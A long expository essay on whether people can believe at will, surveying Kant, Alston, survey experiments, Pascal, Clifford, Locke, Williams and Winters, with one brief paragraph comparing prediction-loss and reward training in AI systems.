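# Why people cannot believe at will, and whether trained AI systems have any comparable limit

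## What it would mean to believe at will

Doxastic involuntarism is the view that people have no voluntary control over their beliefs ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). Doxastic voluntarism holds that they can control at least some of them. Most people can picture a pine tree just by deciding to, and the two views disagree about whether anyone can come to believe something in that way. Immanuel Kant, on the usual reading, thought nobody can. The *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that a former student compiled from Kant's lecture notes, published in 1800, says that if the will acted immediately on conviction, "we would constantly form for ourselves chimeras of a happy condition" and would always hold them to be true (1992 translation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, 2024).

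Kant meant this as a reason to think that the will has no such power, since supposing that it does leads to an absurdity. But the remark also suggests that the inability does people some good. Someone who could believe anything agreeable just by wanting to would first lose track of the disagreeable facts, which are often the ones she needs. Another set of notes from Kant's lectures describes a shopkeeper who works out that he owes more than he owns. He would much rather believe otherwise, but he can't. This is unpleasant for him, but if he could believe otherwise, he would presumably go on borrowing.

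Kant thought that wishes can influence belief. Alix Cohen (2013), in *Kant on Doxastic Voluntarism and its Implications for Epistemic Responsibility*, collects passages in which inclination leads people to examine a question only from the side where they hope the answer lies. On her reading, the will influences belief indirectly, through the choice of what to investigate and when to suspend judgment, and this is enough to make people responsible for what they believe. (Responsibility also drives much of the current debate, which Odoj (2025) traces to work on the ethics of belief at the end of the twentieth century.) A more recent paper, *Room for responsibility*, goes further and argues that Kant was committed to direct voluntary control over most assent. It is therefore safer to use the remark about chimeras to state an idea than to summarize Kant's whole position.

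### The claim

The involuntarist claim that matters here is that recognizing a benefit of holding a belief, other than its being true, does not by itself produce the belief. This is compatible with people having some control over what they believe. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* (Vermaire, 2022) gives the example of believing that Mister Rogers, the American children's television presenter who died in 2003, is still alive and often thinks of one fondly. Vermaire would find this belief comforting, sleep better and be kinder to other people, but recognizing these benefits does nothing to produce the belief.

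Escaping a penalty is also an incentive to believe. But John Locke thought that a magistrate who uses force to make a subject believe something does so in vain, because people cannot believe or reject things at will. He used this to argue for religious toleration, concluding that the law should demand only what is in the subject's power.

In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Jonathan Bennett (1990) asks whether one person could induce another to believe something, and he first sets aside two easy ways of answering yes. In the first case, a friend is sure that Bennett never threatens anybody, and Bennett says he will kick the friend on both shins unless the friend believes him capable of threats. The friend may well come to believe it, but the threat has worked as evidence, and overhearing Bennett threaten someone else would have done just as well. In the second, the inducement leads the friend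 to visit a hypnotist, or to sit through several days of isolation followed by a barrage of propaganda, and that action produces the belief. The remaining question is whether a person can acquire a belief because she sees an advantage in having it, as immediately as she would raise her arm because she thinks it would be good for it to be up.

"Immediately" is ambiguous here. Nerve signals come between the offer of a reward and the arm's going up, so in one sense nobody raises an arm immediately either. Bennett answers that the nerve signals don't count, because nobody has them in mind or aims at them. An intermediate step counts only if the person intentionally takes it as a means to the result. He adds that the inducement can be any advantage the person sees, not just one offered by someone else. Philosophers have no settled name for whatever stops such an advantage from directly producing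 the belief, so we will call it "the barrier".

Involuntarists have to show more than voluntarists do, because their claim covers all beliefs and one genuine exception refutes it. A voluntarist can concede that nobody can believe on request that Mister Rogers is alive, and still hold that, say, a juror with evenly balanced evidence can decide whom to believe. Hardly any contemporary author thinks that every belief is voluntary.

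### Four kinds of control

In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston sorted the ways people control things into four kinds, and many later writers start from his list.

Basic control is the power to do something without having to do anything else. The stock example is raising an arm. If people had basic control over their beliefs, someone holding a closed book could come to believe that the first word on page 3 is "the" just by deciding to.

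Non-basic immediate control is the power to bring something about right away by doing something else, provided the world cooperates. Opening a door is an example, since the door has to swing on its hinges. Similarly, a reader can open a book, look at page 3 and have a belief about its first word within seconds, though she can't choose which belief it will be. In other cases, a person can choose the belief. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can get that belief by switching them on.

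People have long-range control over what they can achieve through a project that runs for weeks or years alongside other activities, such as getting into shape for a marathon. Someone might try to adopt a political creed this way by reading its newspapers, seeking out its adherents and ignoring its critics. Alston doubted that people have reliable long-range control over their beliefs, because such projects so rarely produce the intended belief. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a lecture handout, points out that his doubt assumes an effort must usually succeed to count as control rather than mere influence.

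Alston's last kind is influence, in which a person's conduct affects what she believes although she isn't aiming at any particular belief. Her views may shift if she spends more time with relatives whose politics differ from hers, or if she makes a habit of reflecting carefully. Alston seems also to have counted as influence some deliberate efforts that are unlikely to succeed, such as going to mass in the hope of acquiring faith.

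According to the handout, Alston's list conflates two distinctions, one between quick and slow and the other between causing a thing and doing what it consists in. Writing a dissertation takes years, but the days of drafting make up the writing rather than cause it. Weight loss, by contrast, is an effect of dieting. The uncontroversial examples of control over belief look like weight loss in this respect. Throwing the switch causes a belief about the lights, and reading the newspapers may cause a political conviction, but neither action is itself a case of believing.

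Almost everyone in the debate accepts that people have some indirect control over their beliefs, by routes like these. Most contemporary authors deny that people have basic control over them. If there is a barrier to believing at will, it is a barrier to basic control.

### What "voluntary" means

Authors who agree on all this can still mean different things when they call belief voluntary or involuntary. Many mean direct control, in Alston's basic sense. Others mean that a person can form a belief intentionally, or that she has the same sort of control over her beliefs as over her ordinary actions. Hieronymi, Kieran Setiya and Andrei Buckareff more specifically require believing intentionally for a practical reason, which bears on whether it would be good to hold the belief, rather than an evidential reason, which bears on whether the belief is true.

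Hieronymi argues that the absence of intermediate steps can't be what separates believing from acting. Someone with the godlike power to say "let there be soup" and have soup would make it much more easily than an ordinary cook, but no more voluntarily, since the cook also makes soup voluntarily. Ease can't be what separates them either, because throwing a light switch is very easy and nobody would describe it as believing at will. On her account, a person who could make herself believe something in a single step would still only be *making herself* believe it, and the belief would be the product of a voluntary action, as the soup is. Believing at will would require the believing itself to be an intentional action, and she thinks nothing could be both a belief and an intentional action.

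This may be right about the concept, but it matters less if the worry is Kant's. A dreamer who could give himself any pleasant conviction in one step would be in just as much trouble whether his convictions were voluntary acts or the products of voluntary acts. Either way, he would be harmed because he held them for their pleasantness. The important sense of "voluntary" is therefore the one tied to practical reasons, taken together with Bennett's requirement of immediacy. Bennett himself uses this sense, in which something is voluntary if whether a person does it depends on whether she thinks she has practical reasons to do it.

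Some voluntarists favour a weaker sense of believing at will, on which it is enough that a person believes intentionally for evidential reasons. People may do this all the time, but it would not make their picture of the world less accurate, because what they believe would still depend on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia article cautions, however, that even a sound argument that nobody can believe directly for practical reasons would not rule out direct control over belief in other senses.

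Vermaire raises a harder difficulty. People care about believing at will because they want to know whether they can get the beliefs that would benefit them. Suppose an involuntarist proves that nobody can do this while keeping their standards of evidence fixed. If people can deliberately change those standards first, they can get around the restriction. Vermaire concludes that the existing forms of involuntarism are either false or trivial. That seems too quick for the narrow claim above, since a restriction can matter a great deal when the way around it is long and uncertain. But he is right that the restriction's importance depends on how hard it is to get around.

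### Belief and its neighbours

Several attitudes that resemble belief are voluntary, or at least more voluntary than belief is. In many cases where people seem to decide to believe something, they may be adopting one of these attitudes instead.

The most important is acceptance. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined it as a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not one feels the claim to be true. In a case devised by Carl Ginet, a driver is fifty miles from home when his wife asks whether he locked the front door. He seems to remember that he did, but not clearly, and turning back would be a great nuisance, so he decides that he locked it and drives on. Ginet describes the driver as deciding to believe. Rosell (2009), in *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism*, replies that the driver's conduct shows only acceptance. He treats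 the claim as if it were true for the good practical reason that worrying would be useless, but his evidence is no stronger than before.

A voluntarist can call this distinction a convenient invention. If believing something and accepting it both consist only in being disposed to act as if it were true, then acceptance is belief and the driver has believed at will. Rosell rightly grants that the distinction can't settle the dispute without an independent argument about what belief is. Still, some cases of acceptance without belief are hard to deny. A scientist who adopts a hypothesis to test it usually doesn't already believe it.

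Bennett uses a similar distinction to interpret some famous voluntarists. When Descartes says that people are free to withhold assent in doubtful matters, Bennett takes "assent" to mean an intellectual act, something like inwardly affirming a claim. A person may be free to perform or omit that act without being free to find the claim more or less likely.

Imagining is a clearer case of something people can do at will. Aristotle observed that people can imagine whenever they wish but are not free in forming opinions. Hume based an argument about the nature of belief on this contrast. Anyone can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but nobody can thereby believe that such an animal ever existed. If believing only meant adding a special idea to the thing imagined, people could believe whatever they pleased, because the mind can combine its ideas as it likes. Daily experience shows that they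 can't, so belief must differ from imagination in some other way.

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lotteries raise a problem for the view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it, perhaps 0.95. In a fair draw with a thousand entrants and one winner, a sensible person gives each entrant a 0.999 chance of losing. On this view she believes of each entrant that he will lose, yet it would be absurd for her to conclude that nobody will win. Partly for this reason, some philosophers reserve the word "belief" for acceptance. Bennett has some sympathy with that but uses "belief" for high confidence, because he thinks confidence is what people can't adjust to suit themselves. Most of the literature is about outright belief, and control over credence is rather unexplored. This gap matters because a barrier that stopped people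 from adopting convenient beliefs outright, but let convenience raise their confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, would not protect them much.

### Direction of fit

Comparing belief with desire is the easiest way to see why anyone would want a barrier to believing at will. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the basket. At the end the two lists may look identical. But if both lists include butter and the basket holds margarine instead, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief that disagrees with the world needs correcting, like the detective's list, whereas a desire that disagrees with the world gives the person a reason to change the world.

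The light switch case fits this arrangement. Someone who wants to believe that the lights are on changes the office by turning them on, and the belief then follows the office. A payoff that acted directly would change only the belief and leave the office dark. The idea of direction of fit doesn't prove that this couldn't happen. Somebody could pay the detective to write "butter" whatever he saw, and he would then have a bad record of the shopping. Whether a mental state that arose like that could still be a belief depends on what philosophers mean when they say that belief aims at truth.

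The training of AI systems has a rough counterpart to the two lists. An AI system contains a very large collection of numbers that determine its output for any input, and training adjusts these numbers to improve a score. One such score, prediction loss, measures how far the system's predictions, for instance of the next word in a text, are from what actually came next. Another, reward, measures how good the results of the system's outputs were, as judged by a person or another program. From either score, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction in which the numbers must change to improve the score. It changes them slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. Training on prediction loss adjusts the numbers to match the data, while training on reward adjusts them to produce whatever earned a good score. Both can change the same numbers unless engineers prevent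 it.

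## The inability in experience, and the indirect ways around it

The simplest reason for thinking that people can't believe at will is that when they try, nothing happens. William Alston turned this into a test in the 1988 paper that set out his four kinds of control. He asks readers to start believing immediately, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a motive, he has them imagine being offered $500,000,000 to do it and caring much more about the money than about the truth. Alston found that he couldn't do it and doubted that any human being can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him introducing this as his argument, "if it can be called that", since he only asks people to consider what they can do.

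Alston was arguing against a view held by many philosophers, that a justified belief is one a person is permitted to hold and an unjustified belief is a breach of duty. He thought that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, so talk of duties to believe makes sense only if people have enough control over their beliefs.

The size of the offer matters because hardly anyone would lack motivation with half a billion dollars at stake, whereas lack of motivation is often a fair explanation when someone fails to learn the piano. For this one claim, the test is about as good as an introspective test can be.

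Alston's readers have overwhelming evidence that the United States is independent, so their failure to believe otherwise may show only that nobody can override evidence that strong. People might still be able to believe at will when the evidence is weaker. Richard Feldman considers such a case in a passage that Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) quote in *Choosing and Refusing*. In Rochester, New York, it snows about half the time in winter, and on a typical winter day Feldman is unsure whether it is snowing at the moment. He can't get himself to believe either that it is or that it isn't just by thinking about it.

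Robert Holcot, an English Dominican, made the same observation in the fourteenth century. He thought everyone finds from his own experience that he cannot command his assent to one side of a question when both sides are open to him. Descartes drew the opposite conclusion from his own experience, and counted the freedom to give or withhold assent among the most obvious notions people have. So people who introspect have disagreed about unclear claims, even if they have agreed about British colonies.

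Alston argued that people who think they have decided what to believe about an unclear question have either imagined a choice when no real alternative was open to them or only accepted the claim as a basis for action. Both surely happen. But his method can't show that people never choose a belief in such cases, because it relies on what people find when they look inward, and a juror who reports having decided what to believe is also reporting what she found. His test therefore doesn't settle whether people can choose a belief when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is the voluntarist's strongest case.

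The test also leaves the inability unexplained. A recent paper, *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, treats it as one case of a wider pattern: people have less control over any mental state that commits them to a view of how things are than over imaginative states. The paper traces this pattern to how the mind monitors and controls its own activity. Anthony Booth (2017) reached a similar conclusion by considering suspended judgment. He argued that if people can't believe at will, they can't suspend judgment at will either, and that the usual arguments from the nature of belief don't apply to suspension. He concluded that both inabilities are contingent limits of human psychology. If he is right, creatures with a different psychology might not share them.

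### Whether an inability is a lack of freedom

Sharon Ryan (2003) accepts that people can't believe something obviously false for money, such as that the sky is green, but argues that they may still be free in disbelieving it. As a comparison, she imagines seeing a mother and child walking beside the road as she drives. She asks herself whether to run them over, decides at once not to, and drives on. She couldn't have brought herself to hit them for a million dollars, but in her view she still drives on freely.

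This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an inability to be bribed is always a lack of freedom. It is less good as a comparison between belief and action, because the two inabilities have different sources. The million dollars does count for something with the driver, but her reasons for not killing two people far outweigh it. If the act were less terrible, money would sway her, and she would probably take a slower road for fifty dollars. Making the belief less outrageous doesn't have this effect. Feldman has no evidence against snow and little to lose by believing in it, but fifty dollars would presumably still not make him believe, because money has no weight at all in what he believes.

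Matthias Steup defends a more general version of Ryan's view. He starts from compatibilism about free will, which holds that an action can be free even if prior causes determined it, as long as it came about in the right way, for instance through a process that responds to reasons. He argues that most beliefs meet the same conditions. A juror who weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict really decides what to believe, although the evidence may leave her no alternative. He compares beliefs formed without deliberation to brushing one's teeth, which people do intentionally but automatically. Steup thinks it would be "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free while responding to evidence doesn't.

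Rik Peels objects that responding to reasons isn't enough to make people responsible for their beliefs. Suppose a person's beliefs responded to reasons, but she had no influence over them because she could neither gather evidence nor cultivate better habits of thought. Peels doubts that anyone would hold her responsible for what she believed. He therefore bases responsibility on people's influence over their beliefs.

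Steup's freedom consists in believing what the evidence seems to support, so a person who had it perfectly could not be bribed into a belief. Ryan and Steup may well have shown that people are free in what they believe, in a sense worth having, but whoever is right about responsibility, that freedom does not let people believe something for a reward.

### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Philosophers who look into their own minds disagree, so one remedy is to ask more people. Turri and colleagues did this in seven online experiments with about 1,500 participants in the United States. In the first six, participants read a short story and then rated a statement about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

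They modelled the first story on Erskine Bowles, the White House chief of staff who told a grand jury that he believed President Clinton's denials because he couldn't have stayed in his job otherwise. In the story, a governor tells his staff that anyone who wants to stay must believe that a certain bill will pass. Mrs. Platters wants to stay, so she chooses to believe it. Other participants read versions in which the governor demanded knowledge, a hope-like attitude such as wanting the bill to pass, or another of ten mental states. Among the 350 participants, agreement that Mrs. Platters *can* choose her mental state was highest for belief, at 5.58. In a second experiment, with 334 people, she hears on the radio that people who expect humans to discover intelligent extraterrestrials are more satisfied with their lives. Belief again scored highest, at 6.0.

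These two stories come close to Alston's offer, since Mrs. Platters wants the belief for its payoff. But participants were readier to say that she could choose to believe the claim than that she now believes it *because* she made that choice. Their answers to the second question were not reliably above neutral in the job story and averaged 4.97 in the extraterrestrial story.

In a later experiment with 273 participants, describing Mrs. Platters as extremely strong-willed instead of weak-willed raised agreement that she could choose to believe from 4.77 to 5.51 when 30% of legislators backed the bill, and from 5.06 to 5.62 when 70% did. Neither increase quite reached statistical significance. In another experiment, 213 people read about a man called Malcolm planning a party in the park, and the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether they thought he believed it would rain.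 When the forecast gave a 5% chance of rain and Malcolm chose to believe it would rain, they tended to agree that he believed it (5.63). When the chance was 95% and he refused to believe it, they tended to deny that he did (2.54).

Whether Malcolm saw the evidence himself mattered more. In a fourth story, which 128 people read, he refuses to believe that it is raining. Participants denied that he believed it was raining if he had only read a weather report (2.48), but were evenly split if he had seen what looked like drops hitting the window sill (3.94). This fits Alston's view that perceptual beliefs are the hardest to resist.

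The last two experiments addressed possible objections. In the first, a character called Eric hears a stirring speech and immediately chooses to believe that "we can do the impossible". The 104 participants agreed that he "immediately" (5.74) or "actually" (5.29) believed it, depending on which word they saw, but they didn't agree that someone who resolved to do something impossible thereby did it (3.11). In the final study, 121 people could tick more than one description of Eric, including "accepts" and "imagines". Of the 60 who read that he chose to believe, 57 ticked "believes" and only 22 ticked "accepts".

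Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is certainly conceivable and probably real. The second conclusion depends on the further assumption that ordinary judgments about other minds are mostly accurate. Participants only read about characters who announced that they had believed something at will, and they may simply have taken the characters' word for it. Participants were also fairly willing to say that Mrs. Platters could choose to *know* that the bill would pass, at least when 70% of legislators supported it. The researchers' explanation is that choosing to believe it was all she still had to do to know it. It seems at least as likely that people use "can choose to" rather loosely.

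In *Are We Pre-Theoretically Committed to Doxastic Voluntarism?*, Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2022) give direct evidence of this looseness. They found that people call a belief "chosen" even when the believer plainly acquired it by indirect means. Someone who says that Mrs. Platters can choose to believe may therefore only mean that she can talk herself into it. The word "immediately" in the story about Eric doesn't rule this out, because an indirect route can also be quick, as when someone forms a belief by glancing out of a window. Nottelmann and colleagues go further and argue that surveys can't settle the question if respondents lack the philosophers' distinction between direct and indirect control. That may be too strong, since a researcher could explain the distinction first. But the seven experiments don't measure the power that Alston denied.

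Whether belief seems voluntary also depends on whose beliefs people are asked about. In 2018 the journalist Megan McArdle invited her Twitter followers to try to believe that the sky is red and then, if they were liberals, to try to believe that gay marriage is wrong. She thought the second attempt would be as hopeless as the first, though she allowed that people might drop a few views they didn't much care about. Another journalist, Hamilton Nolan, was talking about other people's beliefs when he maintained that conservatives could change their ideology whenever they liked.

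People consistently credit others with more control over their beliefs than they credit themselves. *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) found this gap across seven studies with more than 3,500 participants in all, according to *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (Dolan, 2020). In one study, whose wording is in the supplement, *People believe that others have more voluntary control over their beliefs*, participants rated whether they themselves, or a person they knew by initials, could choose to believe that human behaviour is not warming the climate. The gap remained when the other person held exactly the same belief, and when that person was a best friend or romantic partner.

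The participants' explanations suggest why. They more often mentioned the evidence for the belief when judging their own control, and more often fell back on general remarks, such as that anyone can choose to believe anything, when judging someone else's. People feel how their own evidence constrains them but forget that other people have evidence too. Cusimano told Dolan that he thinks the feeling of low control is closer to the truth, though he doesn't consider the matter settled. If he is right, participants gave Mrs. Platters high ratings partly because they were judging someone other than themselves.

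Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues later found, in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, that people think others have less control over their beliefs than it first appears. Across six experiments, participants thought that a person can choose to start reasoning but can't overrule it. They thought others could easily adopt a belief that their evidence supported, but couldn't reason their way to one it didn't support unless they first changed what seemed reasonable to them, for instance by forgetting or suppressing information. This is close to what most involuntarists think. Nottelmann (2017) had already concluded, in *Against a descriptive vindication of doxastic voluntarism*, that the psychological evidence doesn't support voluntarism, even if it doesn't decisively refute it, and the later studies give little reason to revise that conclusion.

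### Pascal, the shipowner and the light switch

Pascal made a larger offer than Alston's. In the *Pensées* (1670), he argues that a person who is unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, she loses only a finite amount of worldly pleasure. Call the probability that God exists *p* and the value of the lost pleasure *c*. The expected payoff of believing is then *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is infinite as long as *p* is above zero. Critics have found many faults in this reasoning, but Pascal himself imagines a man who is convinced by it and replies that he still can't believe.

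Pascal advises the man to begin as other believers did, by going to mass, taking holy water and behaving in every way as if he believed. Belief should follow. It may not, but when it does, the reward has produced the belief, because the man chose the belief in advance for the sake of the reward and then acted in ways likely to bring it about. Some of what he does gives him evidence of a sort, since he will hear believers explain themselves, while the rest just wears down his doubts through habit and company.

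A quicker way is to control one's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) summarizes an 1877 essay in which the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send a rickety ship across the Atlantic. Repairs would be expensive and cause a long delay, so he pushes his worries aside until he sincerely believes the ship is safe. He sells the tickets and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford thought the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived. He was just as critical of people who deliberately avoid books and company that might challenge their opinions.

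The shipowner never has to believe anything against the evidence as it appears to him. He only has to think about the ship's past crossings and stop thinking about her timbers. He could judge the evidence he considers perfectly well and still go wrong, because he has chosen which evidence to consider. In motivated reasoning, a person doesn't make even that choice, because a wish biases how they weigh the evidence without their noticing. In *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, Odoj holds that people are responsible for their beliefs because they are capable of this self-deception and can monitor their own thinking.

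But choosing one's evidence works best for people who forget that they are doing it. A woman who reads only one party's newspapers, and remembers that she chose them to persuade herself, has a good reason to discount what she reads in them.

Someone who flips Feldman's light switch to get a belief about the lights doesn't have to forget why he did it. Knowing the reason doesn't undermine the belief, because the lights really are as he believes. But the method works only for facts that people can change, and Feldman himself seems to think that Alston is right about most other beliefs. To earn Alston's $500,000,000 this way for believing that the United States is under British rule, a reader would first have to make it true.

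### Locke's argument and Proast's reply

Locke's case for religious toleration depended on people's inability to believe at will, and it is hard to fault as an argument against commanding belief directly. A threat is an incentive, just as an offer of money is, so someone who can't believe a claim for half a billion dollars can't be expected to believe it for fear of prison.

In 1690 Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, published a reply to Locke. He agreed with Locke that force can't take the place of reasons and arguments in convincing the mind, but he held that it can help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider reasons they would otherwise have ignored. He thought that many dissenters had never examined their religion carefully, and that a moderate penalty might get them to do it.

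Locke could not easily deny that this could work, because his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* allowed that people control their beliefs indirectly, by directing their attention, gathering evidence and deciding whether to reflect, and force can affect whether they do those things. English law had long fined people for staying away from church. Such a fine makes reluctant people attend every Sunday, and Pascal recommended churchgoing as a way to come to believe. A government that also controls the schools and the printers can select the evidence for a whole population, as the shipowner did for himself, and the children may never learn that anyone selected it.

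Locke's better answers to Proast were that the penalties fell on dissenters whether or not they had considered the arguments, and that every magistrate thinks his own religion true, so a general licence to use force would promote false religions as readily as the true one. These are good reasons for toleration, but they don't depend on belief being involuntary. The fact that people can't believe at will protects them only from a ruler who demands belief and does nothing else to bring it about.

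For most claims, then, people cannot believe something directly because they see a reward or penalty for believing it. Rewards and penalties can still influence belief indirectly, through anything people do voluntarily, including what they read, whom they spend time with and which doubts they pursue. Of these indirect methods, only making the claim true, as when someone turns on a light in order to believe that it is on, guarantees that the resulting belief is true. Far more people can use the shipowner's method of setting doubts aside, which works equally well whether or not the ship is sound.

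## Williams's argument that belief at will is impossible

In *Deciding to believe* (1973), Bernard Williams argues that people cannot believe at will because of what belief is. If he was right, a state that somebody could bring on at will would not be a belief. He complains that Hume treated the inability as an accident of how people are made, as if the will just happened to govern some things but not belief. An inability to blush at will would be an accident of that kind. People can make themselves blush by entering or imagining an embarrassing situation, but perhaps nobody can blush directly, in the way that one holds one's breath.

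Robert Holcot, the Dominican who found that he couldn't command his own assent, argued that a man cannot believe a claim unless it appears true to him. In the same passage, translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that a man has no power over how things appear. Believing at will would therefore require a man to believe a claim that didn't appear true to him, which Holcot considered a contradiction. Williams reached a similar conclusion from the idea that beliefs aim at truth.

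### What it means for beliefs to aim at truth

Williams had three things in mind. Beliefs, unlike habits, can be true or false. To believe something is to believe that it is true. And someone who says "I believe that it is raining" normally conveys that it is raining. This is why it would be odd for her to add "but it is not raining", a puzzle that G. E. Moore made famous. The two halves of the remark don't contradict each other, since someone can believe that it is raining when it isn't. The remark is odd only when the speaker is talking about herself, because she then implies in the first half what she denies in the second.

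These points may not capture what is special about belief. Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a lecture handout, objects that the first two also hold for imagining and supposing. A geometry student who supposes that two parallel lines meet supposes something false, but we wouldn't say that her supposition has missed its aim. The oddity of Moore's sentence seems more a consequence of belief's aim than an explanation of it.

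Williams makes a better point in passing, that a man who recognises that his belief is false thereby gives it up. The geometry student, by contrast, can go on supposing that the lines meet when she knows that they don't, and may even be doing so to prove that they don't. This difference seems to be all that Williams's argument needs. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* denies that truth is an aim of belief but holds that evidence of truth constrains belief, so even someone who rejects the slogan may accept the part of it that the argument needs.

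Williams did think that belief involves the will in one respect. He imagines a machine that collects information about its surroundings, draws conclusions and prints them out. Unless it breaks down, it can't print anything that doesn't match its internal state. Williams grants that such a machine knows when an aircraft leaves, but he won't say that it believes anything, because it can't withhold its conclusions or lie about them. He calls its internal states "B-states". He thinks a full believer has to be able to decide whether to say what she believes. He distinguishes this from deciding what to believe, for which he thinks there is little room.

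### The argument in steps

Williams gives his main argument in a single paragraph. Barbara Winters, who published the best-known reply to it in 1979, divided it into steps, and the following version is close to hers:

1. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. She would know that she could acquire it whether or not it was true.
3. Nobody can, in full consciousness, regard a state as a belief about how things are while knowing that she acquired it in that way.
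4. So nobody could know, of any belief she holds, that she acquired it at will.
5. Anyone who can acquire beliefs at will must know that she can.
6. Nobody could know this if, on every occasion when she used the power, she had to believe that she hadn't.
7. So nobody can acquire beliefs at will.

Before discussing what happens after someone acquires a belief at will, Williams tries a shorter argument. He doubts that a person about to produce a state regardless of its truth could think of it, in advance, as a belief. Bennett replies that she could, since she might expect the belief to be false and herself to be deluded, and want exactly that. According to the handout, the shorter argument is attractive because of an ambiguity. It makes little sense to want a belief that is itself indifferent to truth, but a patient can want to be convinced that she will recover without caring whether the conviction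 is correct.

The longer argument begins with a claim that holds most clearly for an unrestricted power to believe at will. Yamada, in *Taking Aim at the Truth*, points out that people might be unable to believe arbitrary claims at will and still be able to believe some claims at will. He extends Ryan's comparison with killing for money by noting that someone who would kill only to prevent a great evil can still kill at will. Perhaps people can choose a belief only when the evidence is fairly balanced. Williams could answer that they could still choose a belief that happened to be false. They could, but they would also have some evidence to point to afterwards, which makes it much easier for them to regard the result as a belief.

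The claim that the believer would know all this is less controversial, although the handout suggests that a baseball player may hit a pitch voluntarily without being fully conscious of what he is doing. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and here Winters made her most useful distinction, between what first produced a belief and what it is now based on. In an example of hers quoted in *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?* (Cormick and Edelszten, 2023), she may have learned from a schoolteacher where the Louvre is, but she has since been to Paris and seen it. Similarly, someone might acquire a belief at will, later find evidence for it, and then freely admit how it began. Cormick and Edelszten compare this to marriage in a country without divorce, where people marry voluntarily but don't stay married by choice.

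Winters therefore defended a narrower thesis, that nobody can think of herself as holding a belief that both arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. Winters imagines a woman who has to decide whether to believe that a gentleman or a hungry tiger is waiting in the next room. The woman leaves a loaded gun behind and walks in, so she apparently believes that it is the gentleman. But if she also thinks that she believes this, she must be taking something, such as the absence of growling, as a sign that it is true, or must suppose that she once had evidence and has forgotten it.

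This thesis is much more plausible than Williams's third step, and it still makes trouble for anyone who wants to believe for a payoff. She might manage to acquire the belief, but she could keep it under examination only if she found evidence for it or imagined that she had. Winters doesn't explain why evidence should turn up when she needs it. (Rik Peels later answered Williams with beliefs that make themselves true, where the evidence comes with the belief.)

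### Roundabout routes

If knowing that a belief had no basis in evidence were enough to destroy it, this would rule out beliefs acquired by slow and indirect methods as well as by an act of will. Williams discusses a father whose son has almost certainly drowned and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. Usually such a father wants his son to be alive, which a hypnotist cannot bring about. But if he wants the belief only because he finds the truth unbearable, he could coherently go to a hypnotist to get it, though Williams thinks this would be deeply irrational.

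Williams suspects that such a man would have to keep giving up beliefs without end. Once he has lost the belief that his son is dead, he must also lose any belief that strongly implies it, and then any belief that might remind him of it. Williams thinks this could destroy the man's whole picture of the world and end in paranoia. This may be the paper's best explanation of why people are better off with a barrier to believing at will. Beliefs have consequences for other beliefs, so someone who adopted one for its benefits would have to keep changing others to maintain it.

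Bennett uses the father's case to object to Williams's argument. The third step doesn't depend on the belief having arrived "just like that", so if it rules out believing at will, it should also rule out acquiring a belief through hypnosis, which Williams accepts as possible.

Cook (1987), in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, accepts that people can't believe at will but denies that those who change their own beliefs indirectly must forget having done so. His example is Nick, an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college, who believes that scripture is the final authority on the origin of species. Nick sees that he will never have a career as a biologist unless he accepts evolution, and he dislikes the idea of pretending all his life. So he enrols at Harvard, expecting that the prestige of his teachers and the strain of constantly talking like an evolutionist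 will change his mind. Six years later he believes in evolution, remembers the whole plan, and smiles at how ignorant he used to be.

Nick can remember the plan and still keep his new belief because the plan also changed his standards of evidence. His younger self would say that social pressure had corrupted him, whereas he now says that social pressure had made him a creationist. Cook insists that the method would have worked as well on an evolutionist with a strong enough motive to become a creationist. Knowing that one acquired a belief for its benefits is therefore a weaker safeguard than Williams supposed, because it protects people only as long as they keep the standards by which they would judge that origin a bad one.

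### Having the power without knowing it

Winters also rejected the claim that anyone who could believe at will would have to know it. According to Buckareff's *Deciding to Believe Redux* (2014), Winters argued that a person might want to believe something without noticing the desire, form an intention she also doesn't notice, and acquire the belief as a result. If she examined her mind afterwards, she would find only the evidence. Even if she could never notice herself believing at will, other people might see her do it and tell her.

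Buckareff is uneasy about the first of these points, because using an ability intentionally seems to require having been aware of it. The handout considers a related worry. People know that they can forget things, although they can't identify a particular fact they have forgotten while they still can't recall it. But people don't forget things on purpose, and they usually learn what they can do on purpose by doing it. The second point looks stronger. If hypnosis works, its clients can know that it works even if none of them remembers a session.

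Bennett turned that second point into a story about Credam, a community whose members can acquire beliefs immediately because they see an advantage in having them. They don't do this often, because it seldom occurs to them that a belief they lack would be good to have. Sometimes a Credamite does it just to amuse the others. Even if he has no talent for acting, he can take on a belief and instantly behave exactly like someone who holds it, because he now does.

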